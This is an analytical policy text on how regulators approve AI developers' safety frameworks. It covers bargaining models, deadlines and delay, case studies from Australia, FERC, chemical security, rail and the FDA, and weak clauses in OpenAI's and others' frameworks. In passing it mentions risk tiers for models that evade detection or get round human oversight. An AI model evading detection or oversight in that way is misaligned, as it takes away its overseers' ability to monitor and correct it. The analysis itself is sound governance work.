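Equally strict frameworks can differ greatly in cost. If the fallback is 8, a developer could propose a framework that is as strict as the government's rule but uses tests better suited to its own models. The regulator would lose nothing by accepting it. Letting companies draft frameworks can therefore be useful even when the fallback leaves them no room to bargain over strictness, which is the benefit Braithwaite hoped for.

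The line also treats a rule that is three points too strict as no worse than one that is three points too weak. A regulator worried about catastrophe might consider each point of weakness twice as bad as a point of excess strictness. A fallback of 14 would then produce a framework of 5 instead of 2, because being three points too weak would be as bad as being six points too strict. Harsh fallbacks work better for regulators who really would stop a company before accepting a weak plan than for regulators under pressure to keep the industry running.

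With full information, the developer always offers just enough to win approval, so the regulator never refuses. In practice, a developer has to guess what the regulator will accept, and sometimes guesses too low. The regulator can also be mistaken. If a developer can make a framework of 4 look like an 8, it can get the weaker framework approved whatever the fallback is.

Letting the regulator amend a draft changes the result most. A regulator that can rewrite the text sets it at 8, whatever the fallback rule is. The developer's only remaining influence comes from knowing more about its models than the regulator does.

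If a regulator can only refuse plans, but can do so as often as it likes, the outcome depends partly on who can wait longer. With a fallback of 0, the developer is only two points from its ideal while they argue, and the regulator is eight points from its own, so the developer can keep sending back nearly the same draft. With a fallback of 14, the developer is twelve points away and the regulator six. If the regulator then announces that it will refuse anything below 7, the developer has good reason to give in first. Repeated refusal can therefore restore some of the pressure that a harsh fallback puts on the developer, provided that the regulator can withstand complaints while it waits. Deadlines for review, discussed in the next section, also affect who can wait longer.

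### Australia's codes and standards

Australia's online safety law has a fallback close to the rule the regulator would prefer. Under the Online Safety Act, which took effect in January 2022, industry associations draft codes for eight parts of the online industry, including social media, search engines and app stores. The eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, can make a code binding by registering it if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". eSafety (2025) explained in a letter that the Commissioner cannot draft or amend a code. But if a code does not meet this test, she can write a binding industry standard instead.

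The associations have been through the process twice, first for illegal material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content, and then for material unsuitable for children, including pornography and content that promotes self-harm. Most of the dates below come from eSafety's *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes* and *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes*. The original deadlines and the dates for the standards come from its *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*.

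| Step | Illegal material | Material unsuitable for children |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner requests codes | 11 April 2022 | 1 July 2024 |
| Original deadline | 9 September 2022 | 19 December 2024 |
| Associations submit drafts | 18 November 2022 | 28 February and 27 March 2025 |
| Commissioner gives a negative preliminary view | 9 February 2023 | April 2025 |
| Associations submit revised drafts | 31 March 2023 | 20 May 2025; some again on 4 July |
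| Commissioner decides | 31 May 2023: accepts five, refuses two; 7 September: accepts the search code | 27 June 2025: registers three; 9 September: registers six |
| Rules take effect | Five codes on 16 December 2023; search code on 12 March 2024; two standards on 22 December 2024 | Last six codes on 9 March 2026 |

Of the two codes she refused in 2023, one covered apps, websites and file storage, and the other covered messaging, dating and gaming services. eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) describes how eSafety suggested that file storage services should at least detect and remove child abuse and terrorist material that experts had already identified. The associations said they couldn't agree, citing privacy and differences between services. The Commissioner refused the code and later wrote what she called stringent standards for both groups of services.

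In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the associations would have offered just enough to avoid this. They may have misjudged how firm the Commissioner was, or they may have preferred to have the government impose an unpopular duty to scan customers' files rather than volunteer for it. The published reasons fit either explanation.

Writing a standard also had disadvantages for the Commissioner. She had to publish a draft and consult the public, and the standards took effect nearly nineteen months after the refusals, a year later than the five codes she accepted. A standard is also less secure than a code, because Parliament can strike it down, while eSafety says industry-drafted codes are free from that scrutiny. For a Commissioner whose ideal is 8, a standard that arrives a year late and might not survive could be no better than an immediate code of 6. In that case, the associations could offer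 6 and expect her to accept it.

Firms had their own reasons to avoid a standard. A company that breaks a standard can face a civil penalty straight away, while one that breaks a code faces a penalty only if it then disobeys the Commissioner's direction to comply. This gives the associations a reason to get a code accepted, though it doesn't change what the Commissioner will accept.

In the second round, the eSafety Commissioner registered all nine codes and wrote no standards. The associations still began with drafts that she considered inadequate, but they revised them within weeks each time she objected. One would expect this from an industry that had seen the regulator carry out its threat. But it is weak evidence that the threat changed their behavior, because the subject was also different, and keeping children away from pornography may have divided the two sides less than searching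 private files. Before the drafting began, eSafety had also set out specific measures it wanted.

The Commissioner objected to how the drafts handled AI in both rounds. In June 2023 she put off her decision on the search code because the draft didn't deal properly with plans to build generative AI into search engines. The associations submitted a new version in August, and she accepted it in September. Two years later she said the draft measures for AI companion chatbots, which hold personal and sometimes sexual conversations with users, didn't cover chatbots inside messaging services and social media. The associations returned revised drafts on 4 July 2025. The six codes she registered that September cover companion chatbots and other generative AI services. They took effect on 9 March 2026, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards*.

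These exchanges show that a regulator without the power to amend a draft can still get it revised while considering it, even when the technology has changed since drafting began. The associations had a reason to cooperate because the Commissioner could have written the rule herself.

The strictness of the final codes is harder to judge. In eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, the Commissioner called the process a success for shared regulation. She acknowledged that many major services already used the measures in the codes, but said the codes would raise standards across the industry. Some of the rules were therefore probably close to what the largest companies would have chosen for themselves, though they could be a real change for smaller or more careless ones. Nine codes passed, which shows that the Commissioner preferred them to writing standards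 herself, but they may not have matched her ideal.

### American electricity standards

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the American electricity regulator, can't write the missing rule itself. Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, an industry body drafts standards to keep the high-voltage grid reliable. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order the industry body to develop a change. FERC gave the drafting role to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in July 2006, according to FMLink's *FERC approves 83 NERC reliability standards* (2007).

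FERC made its first large decision in Order 693, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System*, issued on 16 March 2007. It approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had proposed, six of eight regional differences, and NERC's glossary of terms. In July it denied requests to reconsider the order.

In 2007, if FERC refused a standard, no mandatory standard covered that subject. That puts the fallback near 0, where the simple model predicts that the regulator will approve whatever the industry offers. FERC was tougher than the model predicts and withheld approval from 24 standards. It could also approve a standard that it thought needed work and direct NERC to improve it, so it did not have to choose between the standard as it stood and none.

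This option gave the public a binding rule sooner, but it left the body that had written the rule to improve it. FERC reported in Order 788 that more than 150 of its directives to NERC were still outstanding in November 2013. That number overstates how much NERC had failed to do, because FERC withdrew 41 of the directives in the same order, leaving more than a hundred. According to FERC's *Orders Archives 2013* (2013), it withdrew them because NERC had dealt with them in another way, they duplicated others, or they gave only general guidance.

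Approving a standard also changes the fallback for the next round. Suppose FERC would like a standard of 8 but accepts a 3 because the alternative is 0. If it later refuses a revision, the standard of 3 stays in force. FERC can therefore safely block any attempt to weaken the standard, but under the model NERC has no reason to offer more than 3. A weak first approval can last a long time when the regulator has no power to write the replacement.

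An AI regulator approving its first frameworks could face the same choice as FERC in 2007. If it approves a weak framework with a list of improvements, it would need a way to make the developer carry them out. It could make the approval expire on a fixed date unless the developer has made the changes. The rule that applies after expiry would then be the fallback, and the regulator must be willing to let it take effect.

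### Which fallback would suit AI frameworks

If a legislature required approval but let each developer follow its own text until the regulator approved it, the fallback would be the developer's ideal of 2. In the model, the approved framework would then also be a 2. The regulator could comment, publish its criticism and ask for more, but if it refused the framework, the developer would keep following the same text.

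The FRONTIER Act would leave a developer in a similar position after an adverse review, because the developer's framework would stay in force. The emergency power to halt a model would put little pressure on a developer whose framework was merely weak, because both provisional and final orders require an imminent catastrophic risk. The orders would also be temporary. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary of Commerce renewed it.

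A government minimum gives the regulator more leverage. As a fallback, it would bind only a developer without an approved framework, as Australia's standards bind only industries whose codes failed. A minimum set at 5 would produce a framework of 5, and one set at 8 would produce a framework of 8. The government could also make the minimum a floor that every framework must meet. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach, and would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to issue the requirements. A floor limits what a reluctant regulator can give away. If the fallback is a ban at 14 and the floor is 5, the developer has to offer 5 instead of 2.

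It is difficult to keep the minimum at the right level. A rule that was an 8 when officials wrote it may be a 4 two years later, if models have gained abilities that its tests don't cover. It would then support a framework of only 4 as a fallback. The FRONTIER Act would require a review of the minimum requirements at least once a year, which may still be slow for this technology. Australia's experience also suggests writing the minimum before developers submit their first drafts. Otherwise the regulator has to refuse a framework first and then spend a year or more writing the alternative, with nothing in force in the meantime.

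In addition to minimum standards, ARI proposes that developers halt further development or deployment during any dispute over whether a safety measure is adequate. Delay usually benefits the developer, but under this rule the developer would lose time and revenue until the dispute was resolved.

The regulator's leverage from the halt depends on how willing officials are to enforce it. They might see little harm in holding back one new model for a month. Stopping all of a company's development, or withdrawing a model that hospitals and government departments rely on, would be much harder to defend. ARI itself argues that the United States must not fall behind in AI, and a regulator that shares this view will be reluctant to keep a leading developer idle. The developer could then offer a weak safety measure and expect the regulator to settle quickly. Under ARI's plan, the minimum standards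 would limit how weak the measure could be, so they would matter most when officials were least willing to enforce a halt.

A narrow halt might achieve more than a broad one because, although it is easier on the developer, the regulator is more likely to impose it. Suppose stopping all of a developer's work is a 14 on the regulator's scale, and blocking only the disputed model while leaving older ones available is a 10. The broad halt then produces a framework of 2, and the narrow halt produces a framework of 6.

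A developer that understands this may object less to a drastic ban than to a moderate government standard. In the model, a ban at 14 leaves the developer with the framework it wanted, whereas a standard at 8 forces it to meet the regulator's ideal. The ban is still risky for the developer, because a new official, or the same one after a serious accident, might be willing to impose it. Legislators considering a ban could ask the officials who would enforce it how weak a framework would have to be for them to reject that framework.

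## Setting deadlines and limiting delay

The fallback rule also determines whether a developer gains or loses money when a review runs late.

### What a month of delay is worth

Suppose a new model earns a developer $50 million a month, and the safety measures in an approved framework cost $10 million a month to run. In this hypothetical case, the same delay can help or hurt the developer.

| Millions of dollars | Developer may operate during review | Developer must wait for approval |
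|---|---|---|
| Monthly income during review | 50 | 0 |
| Monthly income after approval, less safety costs | 40 | 40 |
| Effect of one more month of review | gains 10 | loses 40 |
| Effect of six more months | gains 60 | loses 240 |

Suppose the regulator asks for another test that would cost $2 million a month over the two years the model is on sale, or $48 million in all. A developer waiting to release the model would lose that much in about five weeks of arguing, so it will usually agree to the test. A developer already selling the model saves at least $10 million for every month it argues, even if it loses the argument.

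The table counts a month of missed sales as a permanent loss. A late model probably never recovers most of those sales, because competitors release new models every few months. The developer would lose much less if customers bought the model a month later instead.

Approval before release also affects how a company behaves from one product to the next. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that drug companies make more profit from their newest products, so they depend on future approvals. Good standing with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can shorten the wait for approval, which gives a company a reason not to annoy its reviewers. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI, partly because the product is hard to define and the probabilities of its harms are hard to estimate.

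If developers may operate during review, a legislature can make delay unprofitable by charging them more for each month without an approved framework than they save in that month. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $1 million for each day of a violation comes to about $30 million a month, three times the saving in the example. But the penalty would apply to failing to publish a framework on time, so a developer could avoid it by publishing a weak framework and then arguing about improvements indefinitely.

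### Telling deliberate delay from ordinary slowness

Reviews run late for many reasons, and most of them leave a trace in letters, drafts or court files.

| Cause | What the record shows | What would suggest the firm meant it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete filing | The regulator returns the plan for missing information | A published checklist already asked for the missing items |
| Repeated redrafting | Several versions, with dates | The disputed passages hardly change between versions |
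| Requests for guidance | The firm's questions and the dates of the answers | Questions arrive just before a deadline, or repeat earlier ones |
| Litigation | Court filings and orders suspending a rule | The firm objects to one clause but asks the court to suspend the whole rule |
| Lobbying for an extension | Letters, testimony and lobbying disclosures | The firm had done little of the work before it asked |
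| Late technical standards | Missed dates in a committee's timetable | Company members reopen text that the committee had settled |
| Understaffed review | Plans that no official has opened | The industry lobbied to cut the regulator's budget |

None of the signs in the last column proves intent. A company may submit a poor draft because it hired a poor consultant. Comparing the same company's behaviour under different rules would give better evidence. If a developer answers questions within a week when it needs approval to release a model, but takes two months when it doesn't, the difference is probably due to how much it gains or loses from delay. Internal messages about the value of waiting would be stronger evidence still, but a regulator rarely sees them without an investigation or a whistleblower.

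A regulator can also count separately the days it has the plan and the days the firm has it. This would show whose work was holding up the decision, though it wouldn't reveal anyone's motives.

### The queue of chemical security plans

The American programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists shows that a regulator can cause long delays even when industry does not. Congress authorised the programme in 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security issued the rules in 2007. Each high-risk plant had to write a site security plan for the department to approve, and the plants kept operating while they waited for approval.

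By November 2011 the department hadn't approved a single plan. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (April 2013) that the department had given its reviewers no guidance on how to judge the plans. The reviewers used 18 broad performance standards as a checklist, although the law was meant to let plants choose their own measures. Under a second procedure, specialists read each plan one after another, and a single quality reviewer then had to check thousands of plans. Even if a reviewer found a defect early, the department read the whole plan before sending it back.

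A third procedure began in July 2012, with teams reading plans simultaneously and returning defective ones immediately. The department approved 18 plans by the end of the year and expected to reach 30 to 40 a month. It had not yet started on the plans of about 3,120 plants, so GAO calculated how long they would take:

3,120 plans ÷ 40 a month = 78 months, or 6.5 years

3,120 plans ÷ 30 a month = 104 months, or about 8.7 years

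GAO rounded this to between seven and nine years. Even that estimate assumed a pace at least ten times faster than the department had managed. At the average rate since July, three plans a month, the department would have needed more than 86 years to clear the queue. GAO's estimate also left out about 900 plants that were still waiting for a final risk rating.

The department thought a plan could take six months to approve if it needed no changes, and up to 20 months if it went back to the plant. A plant could therefore have postponed spending on security by up to 14 months by sending in a bad draft. But most of GAO's evidence suggests the department caused the delay. One trade association said industry representatives had asked in 2009 for a document of tips on completing the plans, and had waited three years for it. Firms trying to cause delay probably wouldn't have asked for help so early.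 Another association described a member's plan that covered 1,400 questions and ran to nearly 300 pages.

The queue shrank much faster than GAO had projected. By November 2013 the department had approved plans for 362 plants, about 8 per cent of those it regulated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2014). The Hill reported about 750 approvals and 3,200 plans still pending when senators questioned officials in 2014. By April 2015 GAO estimated that about 900 plans remained and would take nine to twelve months, according to The Washington Times (2015). The queue therefore fell by about 2,300 plans in at most sixteen months, or more than 140 a month, although some plants may have left the programme without an approved plan.

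GAO couldn't measure how much the third procedure had improved on the earlier ones, because the department had kept no data on how long those took. A regulator that wants to defend its pace, or show that firms are slowing it down, needs to record dates starting with the first filing.

An AI regulator would have first drafts from only a dozen or so large developers to review, not 3,000, but it would have to keep up with changes to their frameworks. The Congressional Research Service warned in May 2014 that the Department of Homeland Security would probably have to start reinspecting approved chemical plants before it had finished the first round. Suppose twelve AI developers each revise their frameworks twice a year, or two revisions a month between them. A regulator that can review only one a month will be twelve behind after a year and twenty-four behind after two. Developers would then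 be following frameworks that nobody had approved, or approved ones that no longer fitted their models.

### The railways' missed deadline

American railways missed a firm deadline by years. In September 2008 a commuter train hit a freight train in Chatsworth, California, and 25 people died. Congress responded with the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which gave railways until 31 December 2015 to install positive train control on their main passenger lines and on routes carrying the most dangerous chemicals. The system brakes a train automatically if the driver misses a stop signal or goes too fast. Each railway had to submit an implementation plan by April 2010, and the Federal Railroad Administration had 90 days to review it.

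Some of the later delay was outside the railways' control. They had to develop equipment that would work on each other's tracks. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission told them to stop putting up radio antennas while it worked out how to review their effects on historic and tribal sites, which took about a year. But train control was also expensive, and until the deadline the railways could run trains without it. They were in the same position as the developer that saves $10 million a month by operating during review.

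In autumn 2015 several large railways told Congress that, without an extension, they would stop carrying passengers and chemicals such as chlorine rather than break the law. That October, two months before the deadline, Congress extended it to the end of 2018. The law in effect banned railways that missed the deadline from operating, and Congress wasn't willing to let that ban apply to the whole industry at once.

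The 2015 extension had better conditions than the original deadline. Railways had to submit revised plans with a schedule and report their progress every year. They could get up to two more years after 2018 only if they had installed all the equipment, obtained the radio spectrum they needed and begun using the system on part of their network. Most needed the extra time. By the end of December 2020, five years after the first deadline, the system was working on all roughly 57,500 miles of track that required it.

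Purchase orders would help distinguish railways that were unlucky from those that had waited. A railway that had bought its equipment by 2012 and then couldn't install antennas had a good reason to ask for more time, but one that placed its first large orders in 2014 may have been counting on an extension. A legislature could ask for similar evidence before it extends a deadline for AI developers.

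### Europe's unfinished standards

The EU postponed part of the AI Act because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The act puts strict duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device, and the standards were supposed to tell companies how to meet those duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, after consultations found that the standards were missing and that member states had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities.

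The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's client alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was six days before the first duties would have begun. The final dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the original dates from a summary by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Final date | Postponement |
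|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The act's separate duties for developers of frontier models kept their original dates.

Companies helped write the late standards. Two private European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for the work. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts to the drafting committees. Many of these experts work for technology companies or consultancies. They know how the products work, and their employers can afford to pay for their time. But an employer that sells high-risk systems saves money if late standards cause the duties to be postponed.

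This doesn't show that companies stalled the work, because committees that need broad agreement are slow and this one was writing the first standards of their kind. The regulation cites late standards as a reason for the postponement without identifying who delayed them. The committees' records could help settle this by showing which members missed drafting dates or reopened agreed text, and whether their employers were lobbying for a postponement at the time.

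The postponement can also exempt a system for much longer than 16 months. If a company has put even one unit on the market before the duties begin, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. With the invented figures, a company that released its system in November 2027 would go on saving $10 million a month until it made such a change. Most AI companies, however, will want to make one fairly soon.

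Companies that had prepared for August 2026 paid for compliance early, while those that had done nothing got another 16 months. More companies will probably wait the next time the EU sets a deadline that depends on unfinished standards.

The Commission is dealing differently with late standards under another law, the Cyber Resilience Act. It has drafted a two-month extension for the organisations writing them (cyberresilienceact.eu, *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back*, 2026). The amendment can't change when the law applies, so manufacturers would have two months less to work with the finished standards. This is hard on companies with no one on the drafting committee, but it gives those that are represented a reason to finish the standards.

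The FRONTIER Act would set fixed deadlines for some duties but not for hiring an IVO. Developers' frameworks and compliance audits would be due a year after enactment, even if the Commerce Department were late with its minimum requirements. The largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the department first licensed one with the capacity to take on a client. If that licence came 18 months after enactment, they would have until month 30 to hire an IVO, and its first report might not arrive until month 36.

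A lawsuit over the licensing rules or a shortage of qualified applicants would therefore postpone adequacy review. Developers that dislike the review could delay it by disputing how independent an IVO must be. Congress could prevent this by setting a deadline after which the department's own staff would assess any developer that had not hired an IVO.

### Deadlines on the regulator

Companies that can't operate without approval usually want the regulator to have a deadline. American drug companies got one in 1992, when they agreed to pay fees for the review of new drugs and the FDA agreed to decide most applications within six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others. The 12-month limit was cut to ten after 1997. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

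In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, March 2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline were much more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons or to need a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

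The FDA disputed the data. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, said the agency had tried to confirm the numbers and couldn't (In Vivo Blog, 2008). He also said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In July the researchers published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both the original and corrected figures.

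| Share of drugs with a serious safety problem | Approved just before a deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures, March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected figures, July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed many too. The corrections reduced the difference from nearly fivefold to threefold. The new percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few more mistakes could change the result considerably. The two sides may also have counted deadlines differently, because only 28 per cent of the drugs in the corrected study were approved in the two months when Throckmorton said most approvals occurred.

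In a later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) separated the effect of deadlines on timing from their effect on safety. They examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. No such peak existed before the deadlines. For other drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline changed from twelve months to ten.

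Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. One explanation is that the FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its deadlines, while the damage from a bad approval was uncertain and might take years to appear. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that officials had less time at the end of a review to settle warnings and plans for managing a drug's risks.

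The FDA's side also contested this study. Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that it contained clear errors and ignored other likely causes of safety problems. After cleaning the data and accounting for those causes, they found no robust or statistically significant link between the deadlines and safety.

The effect of deadlines on timing is therefore much better established than their effect on safety. A drug with worrying trial results may take longer to review and also be more likely to cause harm, whatever the deadline. That can't easily explain the whole pattern in Carpenter's data, because the safer group included drugs approved well after the deadline. But it also included the quickest approvals, which were probably the easiest cases.

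An AI regulator should still expect its decisions to bunch before a deadline. Carpenter's 2008 team wanted the FDA to rely more on staffing and less on deadlines, according to Psychiatric Times. A regulator can also meet a deadline by refusing an application. Carpenter and colleagues point out that this often just returns the work to the company, at less risk to the agency's reputation. A regulator can therefore have a good record of on-time decisions while companies keep resubmitting the same plan.

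### If the regulator misses its deadline

Legislators who set a deadline must also decide what happens when the regulator misses it. Under deemed approval, the developer's framework takes effect as if the regulator had accepted it. This protects the developer from a slow or hostile official, but gives it a reason to make the review difficult. It could file a very long framework, answer questions slowly and wait for the deadline to pass.

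American drug law used deemed approval from 1938 to 1962. A company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA acted to stop it. In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, wasn't satisfied with the safety data and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to the birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval for new drugs.

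Frances Kelsey could stop thalidomide because she read the file and was willing to annoy the company. Deemed approval, which takes effect when a regulator misses its deadline, is most dangerous when officials don't have time to read applications. If chemical security plans had taken effect automatically after six months, thousands of plants would have had approved plans that no official had opened. The American AI Security Act would create a similar risk by letting a developer release an AI model if the government missed its review deadline.

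Deemed approval is safer for changes that can do little harm, such as a developer adding a test to an approved framework. American stock exchanges can change some of their rules under such time limits.

Under deemed refusal, a plan is rejected if the regulator doesn't decide by the deadline. This protects the public if the firm can't operate without approval, but the firm is then held up by the regulator's slowness and gets no reasons that would help it write a better plan. A right of appeal makes the rule fairer. In England, a builder can take a planning application to a national inspectorate if the local council doesn't decide in time. If an AI developer can operate under its own framework while it waits for approval, deemed refusal puts no pressure on it.

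Interim approval lets the firm go ahead on conditions while the review continues. The Department of Homeland Security did something similar with chemical plants from July 2012, when it began authorising security plans with gaps so that inspectors could visit sooner. Every authorisation noted that the department hadn't fully approved the plant's arrangements for vetting staff, because it hadn't decided how plants should check for links to terrorism. The 18 plans it approved that year carried the same condition. This sped up the queue but left the vetting question open, with no date for settling it.

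Interim approval could let an AI developer release a model to a limited group of customers under the government's minimum standards. Suppose this earned the developer in the earlier example $20 million a month after safety costs, compared with $40 million after full approval. Each month of delay would then cost it $20 million instead of $40 million. The developer would still want a decision, but the regulator would face less pressure to approve a framework it hadn't finished reading.

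Interim approval needs an expiry date, or the developer may settle for the limited release and stop improving its framework. The regulator could use its two clocks to decide what happens on that date. The interim approval would continue for another fixed period if the regulator had used up the time, and would lapse if the developer still owed the regulator answers.

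## Finding weak commitments in a draft

An official who decides on time can still approve a framework that commits the developer to very little. A reviewer can test a clause by imagining a dangerous model and asking whether the developer could release it without breaking the clause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve published frameworks and found many promises too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. Many vague clauses also have a legitimate purpose, so a reviewer who asks for a tighter one needs to know what the developer would lose.

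### Thresholds and tests without numbers

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California's law and the EU Code, OpenAI promises to reduce severe risks to "acceptable levels". OpenAI describes the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, but doesn't state how likely that harm would have to be before it refused to release a model, so a one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-a-million chance could both be acceptable.

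OpenAI's tests have a similar gap. The company compares each model's results with performance levels it set in advance, but it doesn't publish those levels in the framework. It then makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI has reason to be flexible, because one round of testing can miss abilities that users later discover. Publishing the details of a biological weapons test could also help an attacker, but a developer could show a regulator the performance levels in confidence.

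Some imprecise wording makes a developer more careful. Anthropic's extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4 are one example. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that new models might help someone make a biological weapon. "Cannot rule out" is hard to measure, but it leads a developer to strengthen safeguards when in doubt, whereas a clause that requires proof of danger lets the developer release the model without them.

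### Conditions joined by "and"

OpenAI's second risk tier for loss of control describes a model that matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can also reliably evade detection. A model that evades detection but does poorly on long tasks might stay in the first tier. The top tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons are easier to reach because OpenAI joins their conditions with "or".

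Suppose a developer runs three tests. Each catches a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flags a safe model 10 per cent of the time. If the tests' errors are independent, the rule for combining the results strongly affects the overall error rates.

| Safeguards apply if | Dangerous models caught | Safe models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three tests are positive | 51% | 0.1% |
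| At least two are positive | 90% | 3% |
| At least one is positive | 99% | 27% |

A developer can fairly object to the last rule because it would burden more than a quarter of its safe models. The first rule misses almost half of the dangerous models. In practice, tests often miss the same models for the same reason, so the differences in the middle column would be smaller. A reviewer should still ask what happens to a model that meets all but one condition.

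### Discretion and duties to consider

OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". It could comply without asking anyone. A duty to "consider" something is only slightly stronger, because a company can satisfy it by holding a meeting. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, and only if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

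Executives need some discretion because an emergency may not fit any rule, and a fixed duty to shut a model down could hurt customers who depend on it. But the same discretion lets them overrule their safety staff. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can decide without it. A better clause would let executives be stricter than the group but require the board's written consent to be more lenient.

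### Omitted risks and internal use

OpenAI's voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of dangerous ability, and harmful manipulation isn't one of them. OpenAI added manipulation to the newer document because of the EU Code, but called its approach "exploratory" and set no tiers, so no finding about manipulation would trigger a specific response.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better for this risk than testing beforehand. That may be right, and a reviewer can at least dispute it. The AI company Cohere also explained why it left out nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves, saying that research on these dangers was still immature. If a developer leaves out a risk without explanation, a reviewer may not notice.

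Frameworks can also omit a stage of a model's life, such as internal use before release. OpenAI applies its risk process to released models and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model getting round human oversight. That clause might not cover an employee who used an unreleased model to plan an attack. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) quotes OpenAI's disclosure that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

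A developer has to run a model to test it, so some employees need access before the risk assessment is finished. The developer could limit access to a small test team until then.

### Permission to follow a rival

Several frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model without them. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic reasoned that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".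 The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found similar conditions at OpenAI.

These clauses have a serious purpose. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one model, blocking it in another may protect nobody and may drive customers to the less careful company. The Frontier Model Forum has made a related argument against fixed thresholds.

The added risk depends on what attackers would otherwise do. Suppose 1,000 people ask each of two models for help with a weapon. Developer A's safeguards fail 10 times, and developer B's fail 100 times. If A relaxes its safeguards to match B's, its model helps 90 more people. A can call that harmless only if those 90 would have gone to B's model anyway. If a third developer then releases a model whose safeguards fail 200 times, A and B can both relax theirs further.

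A threshold can also contain a hidden comparison with competitors. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so it would stop applying once a rival's model could enable the same attack. OpenAI avoids this problem for biological and chemical weapons by measuring a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays the same whatever competitors release.

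A reviewer could accept a narrow version of the rival clause. The developer would have to show the regulator that the rival's model gives people the dangerous ability. It could then relax only its safeguards against that ability, and would have to restore them if the rival fixed or withdrew its model.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0 per cent on a criterion it didn't mention and 100 per cent if it met the highest standard. Saying that the company "will" do something scored higher than saying that it "may". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and averaged the results for four areas.

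| Area | Median | Best company | Best clauses combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

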